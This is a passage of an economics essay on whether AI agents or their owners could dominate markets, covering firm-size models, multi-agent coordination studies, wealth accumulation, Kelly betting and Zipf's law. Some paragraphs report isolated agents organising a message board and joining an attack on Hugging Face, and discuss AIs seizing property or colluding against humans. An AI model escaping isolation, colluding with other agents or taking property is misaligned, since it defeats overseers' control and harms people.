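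The giant firm sells at average cost in this model because Imas and colleagues define an equilibrium as a state in which every active firm breaks even and no possible entrant could make a profit. They also let an outsider propose to replace the entire industry, an idea they trace to Demsetz and to the theory of contestable markets. The model predicts one seller but rules out high profits by assumption, so it can't be used to judge whether a real firm in that position would earn them.

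The model also leaves out training. There is one type of AI, and any firm can rent as many copies as it likes at a fixed price for computing. Each copy earns only that price, the same result as under free copying. Only humans can earn more than the minimum they would accept, because their number is fixed.

In practice, a newcomer could seldom start at the size of a giant firm. At c = 1.2, a firm one tenth as large would need 58 percent more computing for each unit of output. The leader could price just below the newcomer's cost and keep the difference until someone raised enough money to enter at full scale. Its profits would be high because entering at that scale is difficult, a difficulty the model assumes away. Imas and colleagues call their results scenarios, not forecasts. They say a single giant firm would probably not appear because of regulation, competition among AI providers, limited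 capacity and rigid supply contracts.

### How well agents work together today

Imas and colleagues place current agents below the threshold of 1, though the original studies are less one-sided than their account. They report that teams of agents fail on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, that adding agents lowers performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent, and that uncoordinated groups amplify errors up to 17.2 times.

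*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and found failure rates of 41 to 87 percent, counting failures for any reason. The systems used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. Only about a third of the failures came from agents misunderstanding or ignoring one another. The largest group came from faults in how people had designed the systems, and people could fix many of those without improving the agents.

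The other two figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compared single agents with four kinds of team. It used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gave every arrangement the same tools and computing budget. The losses of 39 to 70 percent occurred on planning tasks in the game Minecraft. A single agent could look up the recipe for a wall, move the stone and craft the wall in three steps. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents and used up its budget on messages.

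On financial analysis, the same kinds of team beat a single agent by 57 to 81 percent, because members could search for different information at the same time. On software engineering, they did slightly worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could do more than 45 percent of the tasks. The factor of 17.2 is an estimate of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause in teams whose members do not talk to each other. The rate of failed tasks rose only by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

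These experiments compare a team with one agent at equal cost, so they don't measure c, which depends on how output changes as a team grows. Of the work Imas and colleagues cite, an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord comes closest to measuring c. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 475*, running ten times as many agents helps about as much as letting one agent use three to five times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. A team of four used twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance but could finish in half the time.

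Imas and colleagues convert Ord's result into a value of 0.48 to 0.68 for how output scales with team size. In their example, the best firm size would then be two to five copies. Those sizes mean little because the 1.75 in the formula is an invented number, but any scaling value below 1 implies that one giant firm has no advantage. Imas and colleagues add that Ord's figure probably understates the value of teams, because customers will often pay for speed.

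Evidence from the autumn of 2026 on teams of agents is mixed. *ToMAS* (2026), which introduces a test of how well agents keep track of what other agents know, reviews earlier comparisons and concludes that simpler arrangements generally beat teams at equal cost. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that large groups of agents will add dramatically to what AI can do. By contrast, Mollick, who teaches and studies management, had expected that people would have to design organizations for agents, but writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) that he now thinks agents are learning to organize themselves.

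In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated set up a message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues call this a coordination failure, since the agents acted on false shared beliefs and neglected their assigned tasks. Clark sees it as a sign that agents can achieve more together than separately. Clark's reading is the relevant one here because c measures only how well agents work together, not whether their goal is good.

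A company can also grow large without any coordination among its copies. If a million copies each keep the books of a different client, none of them has to talk to another. Output then rises in proportion to the number of copies, and a big company's only advantage over a small one is that it spreads its fixed costs over more clients. Imas and colleagues show that in this case firm size has no effect on total output. Poor coordination therefore removes one reason to expect a dominant bookkeeping company, but does not rule it out.

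### Which advantages could a rival copy?

A leader might also have advantages that don't depend on how much its training cost. How well each one protects it depends on whether a rival could obtain the same thing, and at what price.

Hadfield and Koh emphasize the leader's advantage in private data. A rival cannot download the leader's records, but it may be able to replace them by running its own agents at a loss to produce similar records, buying data from customers, or training on the leader's answers, which every customer sees. Customers also usually own their files and can give them to a new supplier. Additional data tends to be less valuable, since the first million corrected errors probably improve an agent more than the tenth million. Private data protects the leader most when records come only from real use and mistakes are rare, as with an agent that runs a power grid. *AI and the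 Economy* lists data and network effects among the reasons to expect concentration but does not measure either.

Learning by doing means that costs fall as a seller gains experience. Suppose the running cost per task drops by 20 percent each time the number of completed tasks doubles. If a newcomer that has completed 125 million tasks has a cost of $1 per task, a leader that has completed a billion has a cost of 51 cents. If the leader then charges 51 cents and stops improving, the newcomer will lose about $120 million before it catches up. That is roughly the price of training another model, so a well-funded rival could pay it. If the leader keeps improving, the newcomer will lose more. The leader's advantage also depends heavily on where the lessons are stored. If the model's developer builds them into its next release, every operator who licenses the model gets them.

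Reputation can protect a leading agent because a rival can copy the agent but not its history. Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers to want good information about when agents fail, and suggest that people will use their current agents to interview and test new ones. Testing software is cheap. If an agent completes 30,000 representative tasks without a failure, buyers can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000, which a human accountant could never prove. At $1 a task, that test costs $30,000. Tests are much less useful, and a long record is worth more, when results take years to appear, as in managing a pension, or when the agent might behave differently once real money is involved. However, if two operators run the same published model, one operator's good record is also evidence about the other's agent.

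Switching costs give a seller some power over its existing customers. A client who buys 1,000 tasks a year and would spend $500 on moving will accept a price up to 50 cents per task above a rival's, if the client looks only one year ahead. The rival can offer to pay the $500. Agents may reduce the cost of moving, since they can collect and compare many quotes and transfer the files. But they may also make switching harder in a new way. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a house-hunting agent that notices its user prefers large windows and nearby parks. A new agent would have to learn this again unless the user could take the old agent's notes along. Sellers who know that customers will stay also tend to offer discounts to win them, so the later margin may only recover the discount.

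Legal permission is the one advantage that engineering cannot reproduce. Its effect depends on how the government grants it. If anyone can get a permit by passing a $10 million safety review, the review is another fixed cost, which adds 20 cents to each of 50 million tasks. If the government issues only two permits, a third company cannot enter unless one of the holders sells. The price of that permit would include most of the profit it is expected to bring, so the buyer would earn little more than a normal return, and the gain would stay with whoever first received the permit.

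## How agents could build up wealth by saving and investing

An agent whose work earns only enough to cover its running costs could still grow rich if it started out with assets and could keep the returns on them. Similarly, the first holder of a scarce permit can sell it and live on the money without working.

Suppose three agents each sell bookkeeping at $1 an hour and spend the whole dollar on chips and electricity. Two of them also own $100 each, which earns 5 percent a year. One reinvests all of its return and has about $13,150 after a century. The other spends half of its return, so its money grows at 2.5 percent a year and reaches about $1,180. The third agent started with no savings and still has none.

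Even $13,150 may be a tiny share of the economy's wealth. If total wealth started at $1 million and also grew at 5 percent, it would reach $131.5 million after a century. The agent that reinvested everything would still own 0.01 percent of it, and the agent that spent half its return would have lost nine tenths of its share. If total wealth grew at only 3 percent, the share of the agent that reinvested everything would rise almost sevenfold in a century. At those rates, it would own everything after about 480 years, and its wealth could then grow no faster than the economy.

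*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* applies similar reasoning to people. If AI does almost all work better and more cheaply than humans, human labor loses its market value, and who is rich depends on the wealth people already hold. Its author fears a static society with a permanent ruling class.

### The most patient owners

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that if some people are more patient than others, the patient will end up with all they could want and everyone else will live at subsistence. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) proved a version of this conjecture in which the most patient households end up with all the capital and the rest live on their wages.

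Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the value an owner places on a dollar spent next year compared with a dollar spent now. In a simple case, an owner with a discount factor of 0.96 reinvests 96 percent of its wealth each year, and an owner with 0.94 reinvests 94 percent. At a 5 percent return, the patient owner's wealth grows by 0.8 percent a year (0.96 × 1.05 = 1.008) and the impatient owner's shrinks by 1.3 percent. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less output, so the return falls. When it reaches about 4.2 percent, the patient owner's wealth holds steady, but the impatient owner's shrinks by 2.1 percent a year, and after a century 12 percent of it remains.

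Becker's households live forever, face no risk, earn the same return and cannot borrow against future wages. Changing who enters or leaves can change the result. In the model of Andolfatto and Redekop (1998), some people die each year and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. Patient people are richer on average, but they never own everything. An agent that passes its savings to a successor with different goals would have a similar effect. In Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, new agents keep arriving with no wealth, much as new copies of an agent would. Depending on the conditions, either the most patient own all the capital or others hold some too. But newcomers can build up capital only if their wages are above subsistence, so that they have something to save.

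If all owners are equally patient, each keeps the share of the wealth it started with. Owners of agents may often be equally patient, because one who sees a rival reinvesting more can quickly change its own agent's instructions to match. But human owners need to withdraw money to live on, so an agent that owned its savings and wanted only to keep running could be more patient than any of them.

### How much to risk

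Most investments are risky, so an investor also has to decide how much to stake. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives tips that are usually right. For bets that pay even money, Kelly's rule is to stake a fraction of current wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. If the tips are right 60 percent of the time, the gambler stakes 20 percent.

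| Share of money staked on each bet | Average result of $100 after 100 bets | Result with 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | $220,000 | $78 |
| 100% | $8.3 billion | $0 |

The $8.3 billion average comes entirely from the tiny chance of winning all 100 bets. Anyone who keeps staking everything is certain to go broke eventually. Kelly proved that, with probability one, a gambler who follows the rule will get ahead of someone who always stakes some other fixed share, and then stay ahead.

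That can take a long time. Nearly 3 percent of gamblers who follow the rule win 50 or fewer of their first 100 bets, which leaves them with $13 or less. Ziemba (2016) says the rule reaches large goals quickly and yields the highest median wealth, but warns that it calls for extremely large bets when a short-term opportunity looks good. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that not every investor wants the fastest long-run growth.

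The rule also applies only if the gambler can reinvest his winnings. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife allows him a dollar a week to bet but won't let him reinvest what he wins. He should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected payoff. An agent whose owner collects its profits every week is in the same position, since it has no capital of its own to protect.

### Which investors survive

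Kelly's gambler bets at fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on what other investors believe and how much money they have. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives an example in which investors buy tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose the event happens 60 percent of the time. One investor knows this, another believes the chance is 50 percent, and they start with equal wealth. Each divides its money between tickets for and against the event according to its own beliefs. The price of a ticket for the event is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, or 55 cents.

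The accurate investor becomes 20 percent richer relative to the other each time the event happens and 20 percent poorer each time it does not. These are the same gains and losses as under Kelly's 20 percent stake. If the event happens in 60 of 100 rounds, the accurate investor ends up 7.5 times as rich as the other and owns 88 percent of the money. The market price has become more accurate, rising to 59 cents, even though neither investor has learned anything.

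Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. Blume and Easley give each investor a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − error of beliefs

They prove that if an investor's index is below the highest one, its share of wealth falls toward zero in the long run. The index does not depend on appetite for risk. Believing an event has a 50 percent chance when the true chance is 60 percent is an error of 0.020. If the investor making that error reinvests 98 percent of its wealth each round and an accurate investor reinvests 95 percent, their indexes are −0.040 and −0.051, and the mistaken investor ends up with nearly all the wealth.

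These results require complete markets, in which investors can trade a claim on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) notes that the results may fail when markets are incomplete. Coury and Sciubba's *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets* (2006) shows that some investors with wrong beliefs then survive, regardless of how patient they are. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices* cites numerical examples in which less informed investors come to dominate. This could happen, for example, if pessimists who cannot buy insurance save more.

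Two of the other conditions fit an economy of agents badly. One is that total resources must not grow too fast, but Hanson's machine economy grows at 45 percent a year. The other is that the set of investors must stay the same. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), new agents keep entering, and the market no longer selects for accurate beliefs.

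### Copying a winning strategy

A rival can copy an investment strategy as easily as it can copy a bookkeeping agent. Kelly noted that extra betting on a favorable outcome pushes its odds toward fair ones. Suppose a tip is right 60 percent of the time. Betting on it is profitable on average if a winning dollar returns $2, but if enough rivals copy the bet, the payout falls to $1.67 and the bet only breaks even on average.

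Once copying has equalized returns, everyone earns the ordinary rate, say 5 percent. An agent with $1 million continues to have 10,000 times as much as one with $100.

### Could the fastest investor absorb everything?

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *If all invested dollars are managed by agents, will competition consolidate*, describes how one company could come to own all the world's valuable businesses. In its scenario, everyone with money gets the same powerful AI and tells it to earn the highest possible return. At first there are thousands of good ideas, and luck puts some agents ahead. Later, agents that think alike compete for what is left. The leaders hold markets that newcomers can hardly enter, such as advanced chip factories, and they know how high they can set their prices without attracting a competitor. The agent whose wealth grows fastest then builds or buys its way into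 one market after another, starting with the next best, and it never becomes too big to manage because it can always copy itself. Eventually one company owns everything worth owning, and people's shares in it depend largely on whose agent was lucky early on.

The post is right that the leading AI labs will have the best models first and that an early lead can have lasting effects. If a lab's investors earned 20 percent a month for six months while everyone else earned 1 percent, their wealth relative to everyone else's would multiply by 2.8, and equal returns afterwards would preserve that ratio.

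It is less convincing when it suggests that agents that spread their investments will probably fall behind. In Kelly's game, staking 40 percent each time loses money with ordinary luck, while staking 10 percent makes money. The fastest-growing investor in any one year is likely to be one that took a big risk and won, and the same policy may ruin it the next year.

The middle steps also conflict with each other. If all agents find the same opportunities, they earn the same return on new investments, and nobody compounds faster. The leader may earn more on its old investments, but this raises its growth rate less and less over time. Suppose it owns $1 trillion of chip factories that earn 15 percent, or $150 billion a year, while everything else earns 6 percent. If the market has no room for more factories, the leader has to reinvest its profits at 6 percent. Its wealth grows by 15 percent in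 the first year but by only 6.7 percent a year after thirty years. It never becomes more than 2.5 times as rich as an investor who started with $1 trillion and earned 6 percent throughout, because a permanent income of $150 billion is worth $2.5 trillion at a 6 percent return.

Buying rivals does not get around this. The owner of a business that earns $6 billion a year will want $100 billion for it, so a leader that buys it controls more but is no richer. If the leader pays in its own shares, the seller becomes a shareholder, so one company could own everything while wealth stayed as spread out as before. A merger makes the owners richer if it reduces competition, as when a single owner cut the number of copies from 9,000 to 4,500. But the sellers would want part of that gain, and competition authorities might block the deal.

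A company of agents can add workers by copying them, but in the model of Imas and colleagues, it keeps gaining from size only if the copies coordinate well. A commenter on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website adds that computing power is scarce, so a giant firm would run short of it. That scarcity limits what firms can do in total, but it doesn't stop a rich firm from outbidding the others for chips.

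In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge gives a reason from biology to expect rivals to survive. When one strategy becomes common, species with different strategies do better, and weaker parties can band together against a leader. In finance, *Survival investment strategies in a continuous-time market model with competition* (2018) describes strategies that guarantee an investor a positive share of total wealth whatever the others do. If such a strategy is available, competitors cannot wipe out an investor who uses it. These mechanisms would give rivals little protection against a company that could cut off their chips or rewrite the law.

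### Where the first savings could come from

Assadi told AXRP that AIs will eventually control most property, because they will earn higher wages than humans and invest the money. If competition keeps those wages down to what it costs to run the AIs, they will need another source of money to invest.

A temporary chip shortage is the most likely source of savings. When there were chips for only 4,000 copies, an hour of work sold for $6, but chip rents rose until the copies had nothing left. An agent that had signed a long chip lease at 80 cents an hour before the shortage would keep $5 an hour. It could save $100 in 20 hours and $43,800 in a year.

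An owner could also give an agent money, perhaps a share of profits to encourage careful work. Under current law, though, the owner could take the money back, so it would not really be a gift.

Luck helps an agent less if it has to borrow all the money it invests. Suppose a project costs $100 and returns either $130 or $80, with equal chances. The average is $105, so a lender who requires an average return of 5 percent will claim the full amount in both cases, and the agent keeps nothing even when the project returns $130. To profit from luck, an agent needs money of its own or a project that is better than the lender's alternatives.

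### What would drain them

A 40 percent tax on investment income would reduce a 5 percent return to 3 percent, and $100 would grow to about $1,920 in a century instead of $13,150. Sarte (1997) proved in *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium* that a tax rate that rises with income can also keep the most patient owner from ending up with all the capital. Suppose capital earns 7 percent before tax. An owner with a discount factor of 0.96 stops accumulating when the tax on its next dollar of income reaches about 40 percent, and an owner with a discount factor of 0.94 stops at about 9 percent, so both keep some capital. *Optimal Progressive Capital Income Taxes in the Infinite Horizon Model* finds that, under certain assumptions, the best tax on capital income above an exemption threshold brings all large fortunes down to a finite level.

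Developers may also have a claim on an AI's earnings. Filan thought a 10 percent levy was a more believable way to repay them than training AIs to hand over their wages. If the levy covered investment income, it would cut the return to 4.5 percent and the $13,150 to about $8,160. If it covered only income from work, it would not reduce the savings.

Copying divides an agent's wealth but doesn't reduce the total. If an agent with $100 splits its money equally among ten copies, each starts with $10 and has $1,315 after a century of full reinvestment. Together they have as much as the agent would have had without copying. But if the number of copies doubles every ten years, there are 1,024 after a century, with less than $13 each. Idle copies do reduce the total, because each costs $8,760 a year to run.

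### Savings after obsolescence

At 5 percent, savings of $175,200 would cover that $8,760 indefinitely, so an agent could retire when newer models took its work. Assadi thinks other AIs would have good reason not to seize these savings, and gives an example with weak "A" AIs, better "B" AIs and very capable "C" AIs. Once the A AIs can no longer do useful work, they are in the same position as retired humans, so they would not want a precedent for taking property from those who are no longer useful. The B AIs have the same reason, since they can expect to become obsolete one day. Even AIs that never expect to be replaced depend on others, who might refuse to work or demand higher wages if their own property looked unsafe.

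Assadi points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80 percent. That example shows how much output a society can lose by expropriating people who produce things. Filan's main doubt is about those who contribute nothing, because the productive AIs could agree to cut them out and still respect one another's property. Filan adds that AIs have a motive for theft that human conquerors lack, since an AI that seizes another's computers can run more copies of itself on them. Assadi answers that computers are easy to destroy, so a threatened AI could leave nothing to steal. Filan replies that valuable computers would probably be better protected.

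*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that AIs might agree to respect one another's property but not humans'. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not get a reputation for theft, and AIs might see taking human property the same way. They might also inspect one another's minds to check who is trustworthy. An obsolete AI that could not take part in these checks might be as vulnerable as a human. Assadi doubts that the checks would work well, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. But he accepts that the case for respecting property fails if AIs coordinate almost perfectly or if one AI becomes powerful enough to need nobody else.

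According to a comment under the LessWrong post, anyone with a small holding faces the same danger. A dominant company could influence laws, charge monopoly prices or use force until small shareholders had lost everything.

Filan also worries that a single breach could bring down the system, because once one AI tries to seize property, the others have less reason to hold back. If each of 200 independent AIs had only a 0.5 percent chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try would be 63 percent. Assadi agrees that this is somewhat concerning and suggests that AIs might police one another, since each would lose if the system collapsed.

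## What the sizes of firms show about lasting advantage

In 1997, more than half of US firms with employees had fewer than five, while six firms had more than 265,000 each. If the largest firms grew through advantages that rivals could not copy, these figures support the view that some agents or their owners will gain a lasting lead. The figures are much weaker evidence for that view if luck alone can produce such differences in size.

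### Zipf's law

Early research on firm sizes mostly used samples that left out small businesses. Compustat, a database of publicly traded companies, covered about 11,000 US firms in 1997, when the Census counted 5.5 million. *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes* (Axtell, 2001) used data on all tax-paying firms and found that for every 1,000 firms with more than 100 workers, about 500 have more than 200 and about 100 have more than 1,000. Economists call this pattern Zipf's law.

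Suppose a million firms follow the rule exactly, so the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size of the largest, and the hundredth is a hundredth. If the largest has a million workers, the smallest has one, and all the firms together have about 14.4 million. The largest firm then employs 7 percent of all workers, the top hundred employ 36 percent, and the smallest 500,000 together employ less than 5 percent.

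An earlier draft, Axtell's *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (2001), includes a count of firms by size that the Census prepared for the study. Each size class is three times as wide as the one before, so under Zipf's law it should contain a third as many firms.

| Workers | Firms in 1997 | Zipf's law, starting from the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 14–40 | 575,228 | 575,228 |
| 41–121 | 190,236 | 191,743 |
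| 122–364 | 53,513 | 63,914 |
| 365–1,093 | 14,903 | 21,305 |
| 1,094–3,280 | 4,909 | 7,102 |
| 3,281–9,841 | 1,657 | 2,367 |
| 9,842–29,524 | 610 | 789 |
| 29,525–88,573 | 178 | 263 |
| 88,574–265,720 | 48 | 88 |
| 265,721–797,161 | 6 | 29 |

Axtell fitted a straight line to the logarithms of firm size and the number of firms. The slope in the published article implies an exponent of 1.059, where 1 would be Zipf's law exactly. A higher exponent means that very large firms are rarer, and even this small difference matters. At 1.059, the largest of a million firms would employ less than 5 percent of the workers, and the top hundred would employ 27 percent.

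### The challenge from confidential records

Kondo, Lewis and Stella (2018), in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions*, re-examined the question using confidential Census records on almost every private firm with at least one employee. They got 1.057 when they repeated Axtell's procedure, which ruled out the data as the problem. They objected to the method because it fits a line through thirteen points, one for each size class, and so gives the class with six giant firms as much influence as the class with 1.6 million firms of two to four workers.

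They instead fitted several distributions to the individual firms. One was the Pareto distribution, the general form of Zipf's law, which allows any exponent. Another was the lognormal, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, so very large firms are much rarer than under the Pareto. The lognormal fitted better overall. The Pareto fitted better only when they left out firms below a cutoff between 25 and 200 workers, and at cutoffs of 400 or more the lognormal again fitted better. Two combinations fitted better still. One is a mixture, in which some firms follow the lognormal and the rest follow the Pareto. In the other, each firm's size is a lognormal number multiplied by a Pareto number.

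These choices make an enormous difference to the weight of the largest firms:

| | Share of jobs in firms with 10,000 or more workers |
|---|---|
| Actual, 1997 | 24.7% |
| Pareto with Axtell's exponent | 36.6% |
| Lognormal | 0.2% |
| Mixture of lognormal and Pareto | 93.2% |
| Lognormal multiplied by Pareto | 15.6% |

Axtell's exponent gives the giants about 50% more jobs than they really had. The mixture has the best statistical fit, but it puts nearly everyone in giant firms because its Pareto part occasionally generates an absurdly large firm. The product comes closest across all the size classes together, though it gives the giants over a third too few jobs. Kondo and colleagues again favor the product in their later article, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023). The direct count is more useful than any of the curves for judging dominance. About 800 of the nearly 5 million firms had a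 quarter of the jobs.

### How luck alone produces giants

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Under this rule, now known as Gibrat's law, a firm with 10,000 workers is as likely to grow by 5 percent as a firm with ten. *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* (Gabaix, 2008) explains the law's consequences.

If firms grow this way and nothing else happens, the gap between large and small firms keeps widening. Growth multiplies a firm's size by a random number each year, which adds a random number to the logarithm of its size. The sum of many such numbers follows a bell curve that widens every year, so firm sizes are lognormal and increasingly spread out. The distribution can become stable, with a heavier tail, only if something stops firms from shrinking indefinitely.

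Suppose that each year every firm has a one-in-three chance of doubling and a two-in-three chance of halving. A firm with 80 workers then goes to 160 or 40, and its expected size next year is still 80. No firm can operate with fewer than ten workers, so a ten-worker firm that would have halved closes instead, and a new ten-worker firm replaces it.

All the firms start with 10 workers. After a year, a third of them have 20. The number of firms with 20 stops growing when as many firms drop from 20 to 10 as rise from 10 to 20. Because a drop is twice as likely as a rise, this happens when there are half as many firms with 20 workers as with 10. By the same reasoning, there are half as many firms with 40 workers as with 20, and so on for each doubling.

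Out of 1,024 firms, on average 512 end up with ten workers, 256 with 20, 128 with 40, and so on up to one with 5,120 and one larger still. This distribution follows Zipf's law, and each size class from ten to 5,120 has 5,120 workers in total. Overcoming Bias' *Inequality Math* illustrates this property of the law with cities.

Newcomers make the exponent slightly higher than 1. Firms at the bottom can only grow, so if the total number of workers is fixed, the firms above them must shrink a little on average. In Gabaix's version with a lower limit, the exponent is

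1 / (1 − smallest size / average size)

If the average firm is 18 times as large as the smallest, this gives an exponent of 1.059, the same as Axtell's figure. Other processes also lead to exponents near 1, so the match doesn't prove that US firms grow by luck.

### Does growth really work this way?

Axtell came to doubt that random growth explains firm sizes. In *Firm Sizes* (2006), he compares one standard model of random growth with the ups and downs of real firms, finds that they look quite different, and calls such models fables. In *On the Emergence of Zipfian Size Distributions*, Axtell and Guerrero propose an alternative in which a firm grows by taking a worker from another firm. If workers who move tend to go to larger firms, that alone produces Zipf's law.

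Timing is another difficulty, because real firms seldom double or halve in a year. Luttmer (2010), in *On the Mechanics of Firm Growth*, points out that if a firm's growth is the sum of many independent successes and failures inside it, it can take hundreds of years for a few large firms to emerge. Real large firms are often much younger than that. Later models avoided this problem by assuming that some firms have higher average growth for long periods, which reintroduces lasting differences between firms.

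Using sales data on millions of Japanese firms, Arata, Yoshikawa and Okamoto (2025) found in *Explaining Zipf's Law by Rapid Growth* that a typical giant firm became one through a single exceptional jump in sales. Outside their best year, fast-growing firms grew much like any other firm, and one jump did little to predict another. Zipf's law also held best among younger firms, whereas the usual random-growth models predict that old firms fill the top ranks. This is good evidence against the idea that winners are steadily better at growing. It doesn't show what caused the jump, which might have been a lucky contract or a product that nobody else could make.

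Real firms also start out unequal, unlike those in the example. Brown, Earle and colleagues (2018) followed all new US employers in one cohort and found that the largest 5 percent had over half of the group's jobs at birth and more than two-thirds by age seven. Most of the inequality existed before the firms had grown at all. Differences between industries explained little of it, so the founders' money, plans or skill presumably mattered.

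### The same sizes from skill

Random growth therefore does not fully explain real firms, but the example shows that equally able firms can end up with very unequal sizes. The firm with 5,120 workers has the same one-in-three chance of doubling next year as every other firm, and it will take 27 years on average to fall back to ten workers. It may make no economic profit at all. A company that pays $1 an hour to run each of its 5,120 copies of a bookkeeping agent, and sells each hour of their work for $1, makes no more profit than a company running ten copies on the same terms. The dispute between Zipf's law and the lognormal does not affect this conclusion, because random growth can produce either.

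Skill can produce the same pattern. In a 1978 article, Robert Lucas proposed that the size of a firm reflects the talent of its manager. Better managers get more out of each worker, but a manager's attention is limited, so each extra worker adds less than the last. Suppose output is the manager's talent multiplied by the number of workers to the power of 0.9, and each firm hires until one more worker would add only as much as the going wage. A manager who is 10 percent more talented then runs a firm 2.6 times as large (1.1 to the tenth power). Managers keep a tenth of their firm's sales, so the more talented manager also earns 2.6 times as much.

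Other theories replace talent with the productivity of the whole firm. They use the same formula and also imply that small differences in ability can lead to huge differences in size. But productivity alone probably does not explain the giant firms. Kondo and colleagues found that the productivity of US factories is closer to a lognormal distribution than to a Pareto. Under Lucas's formula, firm sizes would then be lognormal too, which would leave almost no jobs in giant firms. Kondo and colleagues suggest that a second factor, such as demand for a firm's products, produces the heavy tail of very large firms.

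Firm sizes from a single year can't show whether luck or skill explains them, because either explanation can be made to fit. Records over many years are more informative.

### A century of rising concentration

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitized a century of US tax statistics for *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*. The share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1 percent of corporations rose from 70 percent in 1931 to 97 percent in 2018, and the share held by the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent. Sales are less concentrated, but the top 1 percent's share of them also rose, from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018.

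| Assets held by the largest 1% of corporations | 1930s | 1970s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 72% | 85% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 85% | 95% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 54% | 86% |
| Services | 46% | 57% | 87% |

Explanations that apply only to recent decades, such as the internet or weaker antitrust enforcement since the 1980s, cannot account for the earlier rise in manufacturing.

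The top 1 percent is a large group, though, with about 4,600 corporations in 1930 and 58,000 in 2010. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the 20 or so largest companies tend to find weaker trends. Their figures are therefore better evidence that large companies gained on medium-sized ones than that a handful of firms took over.

Profit margins did not rise along with concentration. Net income as a share of sales collapsed in the Depression, recovered in the 1940s, drifted down until the 1980s and then rose slightly, with no long-run trend. This is an average for all corporations, so profit could still have shifted from small firms to large ones, but it rules out the idea that a century of rising concentration steadily raised margins everywhere. Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power, and they point out that a national chain can raise national concentration while adding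 a competitor in each town it enters.

One explanation for the recent part of the trend is the rise of "superstar firms". David Autor and colleagues argued in 2020 that globalization and new technology made it easier for customers to switch to whichever seller was best, so sales moved to the most productive firms in each industry. These firms spend a smaller share of their income on wages, which helps explain why labor's share of US income has fallen. On this account, stronger competition causes concentration, and the leading firms keep their position only while they remain better than their rivals.

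Concentration may rise even if the leading firms have no growth advantage. Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026) presents research finding that large firms become more important as countries get richer. In the research's model, firms grow by searching for ideas, and Gibrat's law holds throughout, so a large firm is no more likely than a small one to grow by a given percentage. Concentration still rises for a long time because the distribution of firm sizes starts far from Zipf's law and approaches it slowly.

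### Old companies at the top

*Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) traces the origins of the largest US manufacturing and mining companies. The median company was 30 years old in 1917, 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018. In each of those years, an unusual number of the largest companies dated from between 1880 and 1920.

Most leading industrial companies have not stayed on top for a century. If the 1917 leaders had all stayed, the median age of the leading companies in 2018 would have been 131. Only 21 percent of the 1955 leaders were still on the list in 2018, and companies on that list had acquired another 21 percent. Of the 137 companies on the 2018 list that were founded between 1880 and 1920, only 50 had been among the leaders in 1955. The others, such as Clorox and Harley-Davidson, reached the top later.

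Ma and colleagues tested three explanations in a model where firms differ in productivity, which changes randomly every year. In the first, large-scale production became cheaper to adopt between 1860 and 1900. Older firms were too rigid to switch, while new ones adopted it and became more efficient with experience. This version reproduces both the ages and the turnover of the leading firms. In the second, rapid market growth brought in many new firms until 1970, but in that case the largest group of leaders in 2018 should date from the 1960s. In the third, starting a firm became steadily more expensive, but firms founded around 1900 then stand out from even older ones only if turnover is so high that no leader from 1955 would survive until 2018.

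The researchers fitted each version to the ages of the leading firms, so the first version's success in reproducing those ages is only weak evidence for it. Its match with turnover among the leaders is stronger evidence, because the researchers did not fit it to turnover. Evidence from abroad also supports the first explanation. German industry shows the same dominant generation, while British industry, where fewer entrepreneurs invested in very large plants, does not.

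Retailers and wholesalers were different. The median age of the 50 largest was 62 in 1956 and 75 in 2018, and only nine companies from the 1950s list were still on it in 2018. Yet concentration in the sector rose sharply over the same period, with big chains replacing other big chains. Ma and colleagues find no sign that these firms gained a lasting advantage from experience, and suggest that stores may be easier to copy than factories.

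Older companies' dominance extends well beyond the largest firms. Brookings' *The Other Aging of America* reports that firms aged 16 or more employed 60 percent of US private-sector workers in 1992 and 72 percent in 2011.

### If managers and workers could be copied

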